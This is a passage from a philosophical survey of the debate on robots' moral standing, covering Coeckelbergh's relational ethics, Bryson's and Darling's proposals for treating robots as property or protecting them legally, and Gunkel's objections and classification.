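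In 1997 the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren proposed several criteria for moral standing, some relational and some not. Coeckelbergh thinks the two kinds of criterion rest on conflicting pictures of society and are hard to combine. He also dislikes the word "property", which suggests that an entity has consciousness in the way that a person has a car. On a thoroughly relational view, he says, nothing belongs to an entity in that way, and he will speak of properties only if everyone understands that he means properties as they appear to us. By that standard, Søraker's relational properties are not fully relational either.

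In a review of *Growing Moral Relations*, Jac Swart (2013) thinks that relations should complement properties, not replace them. He asks how anyone could distinguish morally between keeping tamed lions and keeping dogs in a circus without mentioning their biology. The example is good because much of what is wrong with keeping the lion seems to come from what lions need, however well it gets on with its trainer. Coeckelbergh does little to show that a person couldn't consider both the lion's needs and its history with the trainer. Both kinds of fact can be relevant even when two theories of society conflict.

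### Social ecology and soft rights

If moral standing comes from social relations, robots can have it only if they can belong to a society. Coeckelbergh finds that the familiar theories of society leave robots out. Contract theorists begin with separate individuals who agree to live together, and utilitarians add up the happiness of individuals. Communitarians hold that a community makes its members who they are, but they normally count only human members.

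He therefore borrows a model from ecology, which studies how organisms depend on one another and on their surroundings. In what he calls a "social ecology", humans and non-humans depend on and adapt to each other, and a robot that takes part in social life is a member. He suggests that the members may not have fixed boundaries or a fixed nature, but says that in the end we don't know.

Coeckelbergh illustrates the idea with pigs. He would have people compare how humans treat pigs in the meat industry with how they treat their pets, rather than start by asking what kind of animal a pig is. The comparison is uncomfortable even for someone with no theory of what goes on in a pig's mind. He wants to compare robots in the same way. If a companion robot deserves more consideration than a welding robot in a car factory, the reason is its relations with people, not its greater intelligence.

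Coeckelbergh therefore thinks it makes no sense to discuss the moral standing of robots in general. The phrase "robot rights" puts all robots into one category and suggests that standing comes with being a robot. His view also implies, though he does not spell this out, that two identical machines could differ in moral standing, for example if one Paro had spent years with the same person and another had never left its box.

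Coeckelbergh suggests "soft rights" for robots that take part in social life. These would be weaker than human rights and would rest on the robot's social role. He soon doubts the term, because "soft" implies that rights based on properties are the proper, hard kind, a view he has just questioned. He says people may need a different vocabulary altogether.

Coeckelbergh gives no example of a soft right. He expects people to have some obligations to robots, but thinks no one can say what they are before looking at particular relationships. This is consistent, but it leaves the proposal rather empty, and an owner could not use it to find out whether she may sell her robot dog. He even says that opponents of robot rights could use his approach, if they too argue from social relations.

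In a footnote, Coeckelbergh asks whether an approach like his can still justify equal respect for all human beings, but he leaves the question open. The question is important because people nobody cares about need human rights most.

### What has to be in place before a robot can matter

*Growing Moral Relations* (2012) starts from the debate about animals, and machines play a smaller part in it. Its most important step is to change the question. Gunkel (2013) explains in his review of the book that Coeckelbergh asks what conditions must hold for an entity to appear to have moral standing, instead of asking what moral standing is. Philosophers since Kant have called this kind of argument transcendental, meaning that it starts from something people do and works back to what makes it possible.

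Coeckelbergh's conditions include language, culture, the human body, technology, religion and geography. He groups them under Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "form of life", the shared background of habits and practices that people grow up in and never agreed to. The body is one of the conditions because people respond to other beings physically as well as in words, and do not fully control how they respond.

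In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (online 2013, print 2014), Coeckelbergh argues that the words people use for a robot are never neutral. Someone who calls it "the machine", "he" or "my companion" has already taken a moral stance. Suppose a visitor to a laboratory feels for a moment that a humanoid robot is watching her. If she immediately tells herself that it is only a machine, she dismisses the experience before considering what it might mean.

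Coeckelbergh blames this habit largely on a Western tradition that he traces to René Descartes, who separated the human soul from animals, machines and the human body. He thinks Western culture has long defined human beings by what they are not. Robots that look like people are useful for this because they are similar enough for the contrast to seem worth drawing. Following Gunkel, he adds that people have also used the idea of a machine to exclude other beings, above all animals.

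Coeckelbergh now also saw a danger in his own position. In 2010 he had said that his approach needed a relational ontology, a theory of what exists in which relations are basic. In the book he insists that the approach is attractive only if nobody takes it for a better description of moral reality. In the later paper he explains that a philosopher who says relations determine an entity's standing merely replaces one set of supposed facts with another. Anyone can ask how the philosopher knows what the relations are and which of them matter, the same questions Coeckelbergh had put to Singer and Regan. Someone with a robot pet also may not experience it in terms of "relations".

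His remedy is to concentrate on the relation between the person who gives standing and the entity that receives it, and to ask how the person came to see the entity as she does. This does not entirely avoid the problem. Swart asks how anyone can establish that a relationship with an entity is *significant*, and studying how people see things will not answer that unless we already have some idea of what makes a relationship significant.

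Benton doubts that relations can come first, since there must be things for them to hold between. Coeckelbergh discusses Benton's work on humans and animals at length and with approval, but Benton says it is less relational than Coeckelbergh takes it to be. He observes that people can't have the same sorts of relation with a grasshopper as with a dog, partly because of what grasshoppers and dogs are like.

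The "growing" in the book's title refers to Coeckelbergh's view that moral thinking changes only as relationships, language and technology change with it, and that philosophers can influence this to some extent at most. He denies that people can simply declare or decide that robots have moral standing. Here he disagrees with Gunkel, who writes of deciding who or what to include. Benton finds Coeckelbergh's view too patient. People in the same society dote on their cats, hunt foxes for pleasure and keep chickens in intensive units, and Benton objects that talk of growth and adaptation does not address how urgent it is to change some of this.

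### The gap between belief and behaviour

In the 2014 paper, Coeckelbergh returns to the properties syllogism and questions both of its premises. Nobody can observe another being's inner states directly, so nobody can be certain that entity *x* has property *p*. There is also no "Book of Values", as he puts it, in which to look up whether *p* confers standing. The syllogism's conclusion is therefore open to doubt as well.

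He then argues that the properties approach would still have a problem even if someone resolved these doubts. People talk to a robot pet as they would to a baby and are careful not to let it fall, even though they know it is a robot. On the properties approach, he says, this behaviour can only be a mistake, and the right response is "Don't you know this is a machine?" He objects that this makes every reaction but one look childish or ignorant and doesn't help us understand how people act.

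Coeckelbergh gives a cultural explanation for why people's experience of robots does not fit their official beliefs. Modern people, he argues, talk and think in categories that do not allow a robot to be more than a thing. The experiments on social responses to machines fit this explanation and Reeves and Nass's evolutionary one equally well. Finding out whether the mismatch is smaller in cultures that divide up the world differently would help to choose between them. Coeckelbergh mentions such cultures but offers no evidence about the size of the mismatch in them.

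The gap is a smaller problem for the properties approach than Coeckelbergh suggests. Someone can enjoy looking after a robot seal without believing that the seal benefits, much as people cry at films. Such behaviour challenges a theory of moral standing only when it expresses a moral judgement, which it often does not.

### A resident and her robot seal

Coeckelbergh's favourite example is an elderly person who has become very attached to a Paro and regards it as a pet or a baby. He says that in such a case we need to discuss the relation, "rather than the 'moral standing' of the robot".

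The care-home resident has spent three years of afternoons with Paro, the robot seal. A discussion of their relation would cover what she calls the seal and what it means to her. It would also cover the other people in the home because, as Coeckelbergh notes, they may encourage the attachment or disapprove of it. It might well include who else she has to talk to. All this is more useful to anyone who cares for her than the fact that Paro is not sentient, which she probably already knows.

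The implications for the seal are less clear. Suppose a night nurse waits until the resident is asleep, picks Paro up by one flipper and throws it into a cupboard. She puts it back undamaged before breakfast, and the resident never finds out. A defender of the tool view sees nothing wrong here apart from the risk to an expensive device. If the nurse has done something worse, the natural explanation is that she has disrespected the resident, which would make her duty regarding the seal indirect. She would have a duty to the seal itself only if it had acquired some standing through those three years of afternoons.

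The nurse also has a relation with Paro, but to her it appears as equipment. Coeckelbergh accepts that an entity can appear in several ways and that none of them has priority in advance. He also says that some ways of seeing are better than others, and that people must judge which from the particular situation. But he does not say what they should look for, which is one reason critics accuse him of relativism.

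Suppose the resident dies and nobody else in the home has any affection for the seal. If its standing came from her attachment, the seal seems to have lost it overnight without changing at all, which would be strange for a being that counts morally for its own sake. A relational ethicist can reply that the phrase "for its own sake" relies on the disputed picture of an isolated entity with a value inside it. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but it makes the seal's standing look very much like the sentimental value of a dead woman's wedding ring.

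### From appearance to obligation

The argument from the resident's experience to a duty would be that Paro appears to her as a companion, and what matters morally about an entity is how it appears, so she owes Paro some of what people owe to companions.

Hume's objection does not apply to this argument, because the middle step is openly a moral claim. In a sentence from *Growing Moral Relations* that Gunkel quotes, Coeckelbergh claims that what counts morally is how the entity appears, not what it is. He supports this by saying that nobody has access to the entity as it is in itself.

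Even if we know robots only as they appear to us, Coeckelbergh needs a further argument to show that a care-home resident's view of Paro, the robotic seal, deserves as much moral weight as a technician's. The technician who opens Paro's casing and sees motors and sensors is also seeing an appearance, but people constantly correct one appearance by another. A stick looks bent in water, and they find that it is straight when they pull it out. A defender of the properties approach can therefore give up all claims about things in themselves and still ask how a robot appears to people who have examined it carefully. Coeckelbergh might reply that the resident is the one who has to live with Paro, but that is a reason to consider her, and he needs to show that the duty is owed to Paro.

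Appearances can also take standing away. Slaves appeared to many of their owners as property, and pigs appear to many people in the meat industry as raw material. Coeckelbergh wants to criticise these ways of seeing, and he rightly thinks it helps to know how people came to have them. But people usually criticise slave owners for ignoring something that slaves had regardless of how they appeared, such as the capacity to suffer or to run their own lives, and this criticism relies on the properties approach.

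Coeckelbergh can avoid these problems by saying he never meant to derive a duty from an appearance. In the 2014 paper he says that he is investigating how people come to ascribe moral standing to robots, and is not making claims about that standing himself. On that reading the argument about Paro isn't his. But in 2010 he had said that his approach would imply some obligations towards some robots, and a study of how people ascribe standing cannot establish when they are right to do so without a moral premise.

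### Whether a relation already gives knowledge

Coeckelbergh has a bolder answer to doubts about other minds. The doubter imagines two separate beings and asks how one could ever know what the other is like. Coeckelbergh replies that nobody starts from there. By the time the resident wonders about Paro she has been holding it for years, and if there is a relation, he argues, there is no gap left to bridge. He calls what she has "knowledge-in-relation". Much of it is tacit, a term he takes from Michael Polanyi for what people know without being able to put it into words, and he urges philosophers to talk to those who design robots and live with them. (He draws here on Emmanuel Levinas and Donna Haraway, who both write about meeting another being face to face.)

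This is partly true. A father whose baby is screaming does not infer her pain from a theory of consciousness, and it would be rather monstrous if he paused to doubt it. Experienced nurses and shepherds know things about the patients and animals in their care that they could not easily explain.

The resident also knows how heavy Paro is in her lap and how it moves when she strokes it. But she can't learn from this whether it feels anything, because it would move in the same way if it felt nothing. Knowing a robot in this way can also leave people mistaken about it. The children who met Robovie had a relation with it in any ordinary sense, yet most of them wrongly rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. Longer acquaintance might have corrected them, but only by giving them the chance to find out more about how Robovie worked.

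Benton makes a similar point about animals. He argues that people who want to treat a being well should do their best to learn how it sees the world and what harms it, by watching it patiently and sometimes by experimenting. Coeckelbergh associates this kind of enquiry with detachment, but Benton answers that people regularly and rightly do it within a life they share with the animals.

Steve Torrance, a philosopher who has written on machine consciousness, raised a different difficulty when he commented on the book at a conference in Birmingham in 2012. He said that Coeckelbergh had posed the problem in Cartesian terms, and so from within the way of thinking he meant to criticise. Descartes searched for certainty by doubting everything he could, and Coeckelbergh's argument against the two premises was that nobody can be certain of them. Coeckelbergh accepts the remark and says that he had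 defeated the standard approach on its own terms, which is fine as a beginning, but that there is no need to demand absolute certainty.

This concession weakens his argument more than he admits. If fallible, everyday knowledge of other beings is good enough, it is good enough for the claim that dogs feel pain and toasters don't, and his sceptical objection to the properties approach loses most of its force. Philosophers who use the approach don't need certainty either. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, give Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* as a recent example of properties-based thinking, and Sebo argues that a high probability of sentience may be enough. Coeckelbergh can still object that the approach neglects relationships. He also suggests, more unsettlingly, that inspecting a being from a distance to see whether it qualifies may itself wrong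 it. This is more persuasive for people and animals than for robots, because someone has to believe that a robot can be wronged before the inspection seems offensive.

Coeckelbergh doubts that robots will become full "others", beings that confront people with a moral claim as another person does, judging by the robots he has experience of and his guesses about future ones. He considers the objection that machines are not vulnerable in the way people are, and plays on the origin of the word "companion", someone with whom one shares bread. He thinks there may be room for moral experiences in which a robot is more than a mere machine to somebody but less than another person. But he says there are more urgent concerns, and the one he names is animals.

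## Bryson's and Darling's proposals for treating robots as things, 2010–2018

Coeckelbergh saw people's attachment to robots as a reason to question the usual test for moral standing. Joanna Bryson and Kate Darling took that attachment just as seriously but concluded that nobody owes robots anything. Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, wanted builders to make only robots that could have no claim on anyone. Darling, a legal scholar at the MIT Media Lab, explored whether the law should, for people's sake, protect some robots from cruelty.

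### Bryson's argument for owning robots

Bryson came across the problem in the mid-1990s at MIT, where she worked on a humanoid robot with a torso, a head and cameras for eyes, but no arms. The robot didn't work. As she told Eric Molinsky in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of his podcast about imaginary worlds, people who came by said it would be unethical to unplug it. When she said it wasn't plugged in, they said it would be unethical to unplug it if she ever did plug it in. She and a friend, Phil Kime, wrote a paper about this reaction, but the paper got little notice, so when she had another chance to make the case she chose a title meant to attract attention.

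Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should build, market and legally regard robots as slaves and not as companions of equal rank. By a slave she means a servant that someone owns, and she says explicitly that she does not mean a person that someone owns. Her definition of a robot is broad. It covers any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action, including a digital assistant that only listens and talks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

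1. People design, make and own robots, and decide directly or indirectly what goals a robot has.
2. A robot will therefore mind being a servant only if somebody builds it to mind.
3. If people treat robots as peers, they blame machines for human decisions, and they give machines time and money that other people need.
4. People will always own what they manufacture, and it would be wrong to own a being with moral standing.
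5. So builders should make robots that nobody owes anything to, and sellers and the law should present these robots as property.

Bryson's argument is better than the claim that robots are tools because people made them. It includes moral premises, so it doesn't break Hume's rule against deriving an "ought" from facts alone, and it doesn't imply that a being's origin settles what people owe it. Bryson thinks an engineer can build a robot that has no welfare, which a farmer cannot do when breeding sheep.

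She uses this to answer the worry that robot servants would feel exploited. A robot can't be frustrated unless somebody gives it goals it cannot reach, and it can't suffer from frustration unless somebody programs it to find that distressing. An owner can abuse a robot only as he can abuse a car, a piano or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. Builders might sensibly program a robot to detect rough handling, avoid the person responsible and tell the owner, but it could do all this without suffering.

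Bryson's answer depends on builders knowing which features would make a machine suffer. If they don't know, they might include those features by accident. This does not much trouble Bryson, since she doubts that engineers could make a robot suffer even if they tried.

Bryson agrees with Johnson about responsibility. She compares blaming a robot to blaming only the privates for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, when the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in. She also sees no reason to expect moral agency from a mobile gun but not from a dishwasher. She gives the example of a railway station without staff. When a train fails to stop there at six on a Sunday morning, nobody apologises or finds passengers a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a salary and lowered the standard of service it answers for, from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do.

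The argument about time and money is weaker. Bryson says that people have limited attention for social relationships, and she suspects that radio, television and computer games have already taken much of it from friends and neighbours. Her evidence is the decline in American community life documented by the political scientist Robert Putnam, but she says only that her explanation is likely. She also grants that isolated old people are healthier when they have a dog, and that strong attachment to a robot may do some people more good than harm. How far the argument applies to the care-home resident with the robot seal depends largely on whether she would otherwise have spent those afternoons with other people or alone.

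The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended erring on the side of generosity to machines, because trivialising a sentient being would be such a serious mistake. Bryson sympathises, but replies that being too generous to machines harms people.

### What builders should do

Bryson puts most of the burden on builders, who she says have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no duties. She wants builders to mass-produce robots' bodies and continuously back up their memories somewhere else, so that nobody hesitates to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. She also argues that robots should not look human if builders can avoid it, and that owners should have access to the program behind the friendly interface so that they understand more accurately what a robot is.

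Bryson says that if a robot were a unique work of art, people would owe it whatever they owe other works of art. Otherwise, in her view, they have obligations *regarding* robots but not *to* them. Kant held a similar view of dogs, though he was concerned about cruelty, whereas Bryson is concerned about misplaced affection.

Similar ideas soon appeared in official British advice. In 2010 two research councils invited about two dozen experts, including Bryson, to work out how robots should fit into society. The group drew up five "Principles of Robotics". Under two of them, designers should not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users, and people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot.

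A proposal of this kind concerns what to build, how to sell it and how the law should classify it, so the experiments on attachment do not refute it. Bryson wants builders to be careful partly because she was astonished at how readily people felt obliged to her armless robot. Evidence of attachment would count against her if it showed that her remedies don't work. Soldiers' attachment to the PackBot is some evidence of this, since it suggests that a plain design may not prevent attachment. But the bomb-disposal specialists still regarded their robots as tools, which would probably satisfy Bryson.

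### Moral standing as a society's choice

In her later paper *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, published in a journal in 2018 after years of drafts, Bryson denies that anyone can discover whether AI is a moral patient. She argues that societies construct both their machines and their ethical systems, so they have to decide what place AI should have. She defines a moral patient as something whose wellbeing a society "deems itself responsible for preserving" (quoted in Müller 2021, *Is it time for robot rights?*). By this definition, she says, people already treat some artefacts as patients, such as particular books and flags.

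A society could therefore make a robot a moral patient by taking responsibility for its wellbeing, but Bryson thinks no society should. She doubts that anyone could construct a coherent ethics in which giving AI this standing would be right, and she thinks it is easier to change what engineers build than to overhaul a society's morals. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

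This brings Bryson closer to Coeckelbergh than her title would suggest. Müller discusses her definition alongside other writers who explain moral standing by how people relate to things. But Coeckelbergh thinks moral standing grows out of relationships that nobody fully controls, while Bryson treats it as a policy choice and recommends withholding it from robots.

Bryson's definition of a moral patient has the same problem with slavery as Coeckelbergh's appeal to appearances. It implies that slave owners who accepted no responsibility for their slaves' wellbeing were not mistaken about who was a patient. Bryson could reply that their society had chosen a terrible ethics, but a defender of the properties approach will ask what about the slaves made it terrible, and whether a future robot could have the same property. Her best answer is probably the practical one she gave in 2010, that engineers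 should not build such a robot.

### The word "slave"

Many readers took Bryson's title to mean that robots might be like people and that it would still be fine to treat them badly. She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so calling robots slaves would make it obvious that they are not human. In her blog post *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) accepts that this did not work. She writes that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she has stopped using the line in talks. She told Molinsky that she regretted it. In a note added in 2021, she says that the metaphor may now seem insane, but that "master" and "slave" used to be common terms in electrical engineering.

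She has continued to make this argument. In the blog post, she describes the artificial workers of the Czech play *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* as modified clones rather than robots. She argues that they would inherit apes' difficulty with being subordinate, so owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. In a 2016 note, she repeats that nobody should own a being with moral standing, and that manufacturers should therefore not produce one.

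### Darling's case for legal protection

Darling would change the law rather than the robots. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a conference paper that became a book chapter in 2016, Darling (2012) asks whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to laws against animal abuse.

In a short essay of the same title, Darling contrasts *Blade Runner* with the novel it is based on. The androids in the film have human-like emotions. In the novel, the main character falls in love with an android that only pretends to return his feelings, and he stays attached even though he knows this. She thinks the novel describes a plausible future, in which people's moral concern for robots depends more on their own feelings than on anything inside the robots. She suggests that the law may at some point be justified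 in treating social robots differently from toasters, because social robots are designed to engage people socially and toasters only to make toast.

Part of Darling's case is an analogy with animals. People usually say they protect animals because animals feel pain, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, Darling thinks they also do so because they bond with them. The analogy rests on a large assumption, quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), that society wants to protect animals out of attachment and "regardless of their capacities". If so, it might want to protect robots for the same reason. Singer and Regan would accept that attachment explains which animals people protect, but call this a fault in the law.

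Darling also extends Kant's argument about the old dog to lifelike robots. Gizmodo's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?* quotes her example of parents who stop their toddler from kicking the family's robot pet, partly because the robot was expensive and partly to discourage behaviour that could do harm elsewhere. She adds, on utilitarian grounds, that if many people would like robots to have some protection and the law is easy to adjust, it may be worth adjusting.

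To see how strong these feelings are, Darling held a workshop at which she told participants to destroy Pleo, the toy dinosaur robot. Smithsonian Magazine reports that after much hand-wringing, one reluctant man hit a toy with a hatchet, and the room fell silent for several seconds. The participants were watching one another, which may have made some more reluctant, but the scene fits the distress viewers felt at the video of someone torturing a Pleo.

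For the Kantian argument to work, cruelty to robots must cause cruelty to people or animals; strong feelings are not enough. Darling is careful about this. In an interview with Lalji, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, she says that in most American states, animal abuse in a household with children automatically triggers a child-abuse investigation. If the connection extends to robots, she says, the authorities may want to keep an eye on the children and pets of people who brutalise their robots. But this example treats cruelty as a warning sign, which need not be a cause. A violent man may kick the dog, the robot and the child because he is violent. A law that protected the robot would then do nothing for the child, and might even hide the warning sign.

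Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports that Darling ended a talk that year by asking for more experiments on how people bond with robots. Jessa Lingel, an audience member, asked whether robots should then also have labour protections, or even unions. Darling replied that rights should follow needs, and that there is no evidence that robots mind working long hours. This is sensible, but there is no evidence that they mind being kicked either. If rights follow needs, she is proposing a restriction on what people may do, for the benefit of other people, rather than a right for robots.

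The restriction could still have practical effects. Property law already forbids a stranger from smashing someone's robot dog, but a law modelled on animal abuse laws would also restrict the dog's owner. Darling and Bryson do disagree about such a law. Bryson points out that people disapprove of someone who takes a sledgehammer to their own rare car, though no law forbids it, and she thinks the same common decency is enough for robots.

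Other philosophers have since developed the indirect argument. Flattery describes the argument's conclusion as a strong moral reason to treat some robots as if they had moral standing, even if no robot could ever have it. Sweeney discusses four arguments for restricting violence towards robots because of the harm it might do to society, and deals separately with the idea that people's emotional reactions to robots and relationships with them should in themselves earn robots rights. Darling uses both kinds of reasoning. But the Kantian argument can also support Bryson's position, because people who fear that abusing lifelike robots corrupts us could stop making such robots instead of protecting them.

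### Gunkel's four answers

In 2018 Gunkel, who teaches at Northern Illinois University, published an essay called *The other question* and a book called *Robot Rights*. He sorted the debate by two questions, whether robots *can* have rights and whether they *should*. Each question has two answers, which gives four possible positions:

| | Robots should not have rights | Robots should have rights |
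|---|---|---|
| **Robots cannot have rights** | The tool view | Darling |
| **Robots can have rights** | Bryson | The properties approach |

The tool view rules out rights for any robot, while the properties approach would grant rights to a robot with the required properties. Gunkel counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who take the properties approach. Bryson believes people could produce a robot that has a claim on them, or decide to grant a robot such a claim, but should do neither. Darling finds nothing in present robots that could give them rights, but thinks the law might well protect them anyway.

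Bryson has her place in the table because she admits that a robot with moral standing is possible, and so thinks that builders should avoid making one. She still holds the tool view about responsibility. Only a year earlier, Gunkel had supported the tool view by quoting her remark that there would be no robots without deliberate human decisions to create them.

### Gunkel's objections to Bryson

Gunkel objects that Bryson's proposal requires people to suppress their responses to social robots, even though many can't help reacting to them as more than appliances.

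Bryson accepts that people will talk to their robots, just as some people talk to plants and others to doorknobs, and she sees no need to stop them from naming or petting a robot. She only wants most people to understand that robots are machines and to spend about as much time and money on them as their usefulness warrants. Molinsky asked her about a video that had made him uneasy, in which a Boston Dynamics engineer kept poking a humanoid robot with a stick while it tried to lift boxes. Bryson said that she was consciously impressed by the engineering but had the same gut reaction as he did. Her proposal only requires people not to take such a reaction as evidence of what they owe the robot.

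Part of Gunkel's objection still holds. Bryson wants builders to avoid human-like designs and to make robots utterly replaceable, but the designers of a social robot want people to respond to it, and a companion that no one would mind replacing may not be much of a companion. People like the care-home resident would lose out under Bryson's proposal. The resident wouldn't have to suppress her feelings for Paro, but only because the home would never have bought one. Bryson accepts that robots can benefit isolated people, so she has a reason to allow exceptions, but she does not say how many or for whom.

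Gunkel also objects that Bryson's proposal would create a class of servants, which would be bad for a society even if the servants felt nothing. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, makes a similar point in Molinsky's programme. He says that people who treat a thing as a slave will "develop certain symptoms", whether or not the thing is conscious. He also compares the claim that robots are not human to what defenders of slavery said about black Americans.

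The comparison is unfair to Bryson, because her claims about robots are true, while those the defenders of slavery made about their slaves were false. She also doesn't romanticize domestic service. She notes that Virginia Woolf paid her live-in servants one per cent of her income, and says the great difficulty with human servants is that they have their own goals, which they deserve to be able to pursue. She wants machines to do the work so that no person has to be a servant.

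Hampton's remark about symptoms is harder to dismiss. Like the claim Darling takes from Kant, it concerns how people's habits develop and needs the same sort of evidence. Owning a washing machine doesn't seem to make people domineering, but the risk is presumably greater with a machine that looks like a maid, answers politely and never refuses. This gives Bryson another reason to keep robots from looking human. But she weakened her case by choosing a metaphor that encourages owners to think of themselves as masters. Her 2010 chapter already contained a better metaphor for people who object to having any kind of servant. She suggests that if a robot's only goals are those it takes from its owner, the owner can think of it as an extension of himself.

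### Gunkel's objections to Darling

Gunkel objects that Darling makes the protection of robots depend on people's feelings, which vary. One person may be willing to strike a Pleo with a hatchet when another cannot bear to hurt it. A robot with big eyes would get more protection than the same machine in a grey box, and might lose that protection once the public got used to it. Heyselaar's finding that people no longer flatter desktop computers suggests that such a loss could happen.

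Darling could reply that legislators routinely deal with varying feelings. A law against abusing robot pets could list the kinds of robot it covers without measuring each person's affection, and legislators could amend the list if attitudes changed. The variation also matters little to her Kantian argument, because a man who feels nothing as he beats a robot dog may be the one most in need of restraint. The objection would be far more serious if Darling claimed that people's feelings give robots moral standing, but she is only saying what the law might do.

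He also objects, as Coeckelbergh did to indirect duties in general, that she protects robots solely for the benefit of human beings.

Darling can agree with Gunkel's complaint. She has told Lalji that people should sometimes use robots strictly as tools, and she doesn't think that a present-day robot has any good of its own for a law to serve. Gunkel can count this as a defect only by assuming that robots may have a claim on people in their own right, which is the point in dispute. The complaint has force against Kant's account of the dog, because a dog can suffer, but it is not obvious that Darling has left anyone out when the victim is a Pleo.

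Darling's proposal is more vulnerable to empirical evidence. If torturing robots turned out not to make people crueller, the public's attachment to robots would still be a reason to give them some protection, but probably not a strong enough reason to prosecute people for mistreating their own robots.

### Müller's objection to the classification

The German philosopher Vincent Müller thinks Gunkel's table is faulty. In his view, only the two positions in the bottom row, where robots can have rights, look plausible. If robots cannot have rights, it is superfluous to add that they should not, and saying that they should looks like a contradiction, which is awkward for Darling.

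Darling can escape the contradiction because "rights" has two meanings here. She doubts that present robots have anything in them that would give them *moral* rights, and suggests that legislators might give them *legal* protection, just as they can protect a listed building. The contradiction looks so stark to Müller because he sets legal rights aside as irrelevant to moral standing. But defending Darling this way undermines the table. If "rights" means moral rights in the "can" question and legal rights in the "should" question, the four positions are not rival answers to the same pair of questions.

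Müller is also surprised that the table has no dimension of time, since a philosopher may well think that no existing robot can have rights but that some future robot could. Gunkel cites John Searle, a well-known critic of the idea that computers can think, as someone who holds that robots cannot have rights. But Müller points to the computer ethicist James Moor, who noted that even Searle does not argue that machines could never have the features of a full moral agent. Gunkel also says that Luciano Floridi and the roboticist Alan Winfield find robot rights unthinkable, and so places them outside the table. According to Müller, they say only that current and foreseeable robots lack the necessary properties.

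Bryson and Darling disagree less once their claims are tied to particular times. Both deny that the robots of the 2010s had moral standing. When Bryson says that robots can have it, she means that someone might build such machines or a society might grant them that status, and by "should not" she advises against doing either. Darling's "should" concerns robots already on sale. Someone could consistently follow both by asking engineers to stop making robots designed to elicit sympathy and supporting laws that discourage people from torturing existing ones.

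Gunkel himself eventually rejects the table, though for a different reason. He concludes that it fails because the factual question of what robots can have is not neatly distinct from the moral question of what they should have. Müller replies that the table's difficulties are no reason to abandon the distinction between "is" and "ought".

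## Gunkel's charge that the tool view begs the question, 2012–2023

Gunkel's quarrel with Bryson and Darling is part of a longer argument against the tool view itself. He trained in both media studies and philosophy (*Do Machines Have Rights?*, a 2013 interview with Kellogg), and much of the argument begins with how people communicate. *Apocalypse Not* (Gunkel and Cripe, 2014) borrows a distinction from the communication scholars Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert between communicating *through* a computer, as when people email a friend, and communicating *with* one, as when the computer itself answers them. The tool view suits email well enough, but Gunkel thinks it fails when the computer is the other party.

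Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) trace this work to 2007, when Gunkel began asking whether robots and other artefacts could be "others" in the sense of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. For Levinas, another person makes a claim on me before I know what they are. Gunkel developed the argument in three books, *The Machine Question* (2012), *Robot Rights* (2018) and *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), and in the article *Mind the gap* (2017).

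### Machines that take the worker's place

In his essay on technology, Heidegger calls a jet airliner a machine and remarks in passing that one might discuss Hegel's definition of a machine as a self-sufficient tool, but he doesn't discuss it further. Gunkel takes up this definition, which Hegel gave in lectures at Jena between 1805 and 1807. Karl Marx later used the same idea in *Capital*. A craftsman works with a tool, while a machine, once someone starts it, works with its own tools and does what the craftsman used to do. Gunkel concludes that a machine replaces the worker, not the worker's tool. Gunkel and Cripe add that the Luddites, the English textile workers who rebelled between 1811 and 1817, likewise saw the new automatic weaving machines as rivals rather than as better equipment.

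Gunkel's modern example is the self-driving car, which still has wheels and seats and takes people to the same places, so it replaces the driver rather than the car. In February 2016 the American road-safety regulator told Google that, for a car of Google's design, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system rather than any of the occupants, who would have been unable to drive it. Gunkel and Cripe describe a similar reversal at banks, where they think the employee has become the instrument because a program decides whether to lend and the employee reads the decision out over the telephone.

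Two cases that Gunkel discusses challenge the claim that people are always responsible for what machines do. One is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the other is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to post bigoted remarks from the people who talked to it. One of AlphaGo's creators said that the team had no idea what moves it would make. Microsoft apologised for Tay's remarks, but as Gunkel reads the apology, the company accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee them. Gunkel doesn't want anyone to blame the programs, and he points out that AlphaGo could not explain its moves when asked. He thinks there is now a gap where a person used to be responsible. Johnson's answer, that makers are responsible for the risk they take, closes most of the gap in a case like Tay, because Microsoft chose to release the program and can answer for that choice.

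The argument gives much weaker support to claims about moral standing. The washing machine replaced the laundress, but nobody owes it anything. The regulator was also careful here, identifying the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving. A machine that replaces a worker is still a means to human ends. Marx himself begins his chapter on machinery by calling it a means of producing surplus value, which goes to the factory owner. A defender of the tool view can therefore accept everything Marx says about the weaver and still hold that the loom is now the owner's instrument.

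### A robot "somewhere in between"

In July 2014 the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal introduced Jibo, a small talking robot she had created for the home, in a video meant to attract advance orders. The video presents a car, a house and a toothbrush as your things. Then it shows a family photograph, and Breazeal says these are the things that matter. The video places Jibo "somewhere in between".

Gunkel connects the video with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's distinction between "who" and "what". The toothbrush is a what, and each person in the photograph is a who. Breazeal presents Jibo as neither, and Gunkel compares it to the family dog, which also has an ambiguous place in the household. In a footnote, he says that robots with the same standing as human beings belong to science fiction. He is concerned that a robot like Jibo makes it harder to decide who has standing and what doesn't.

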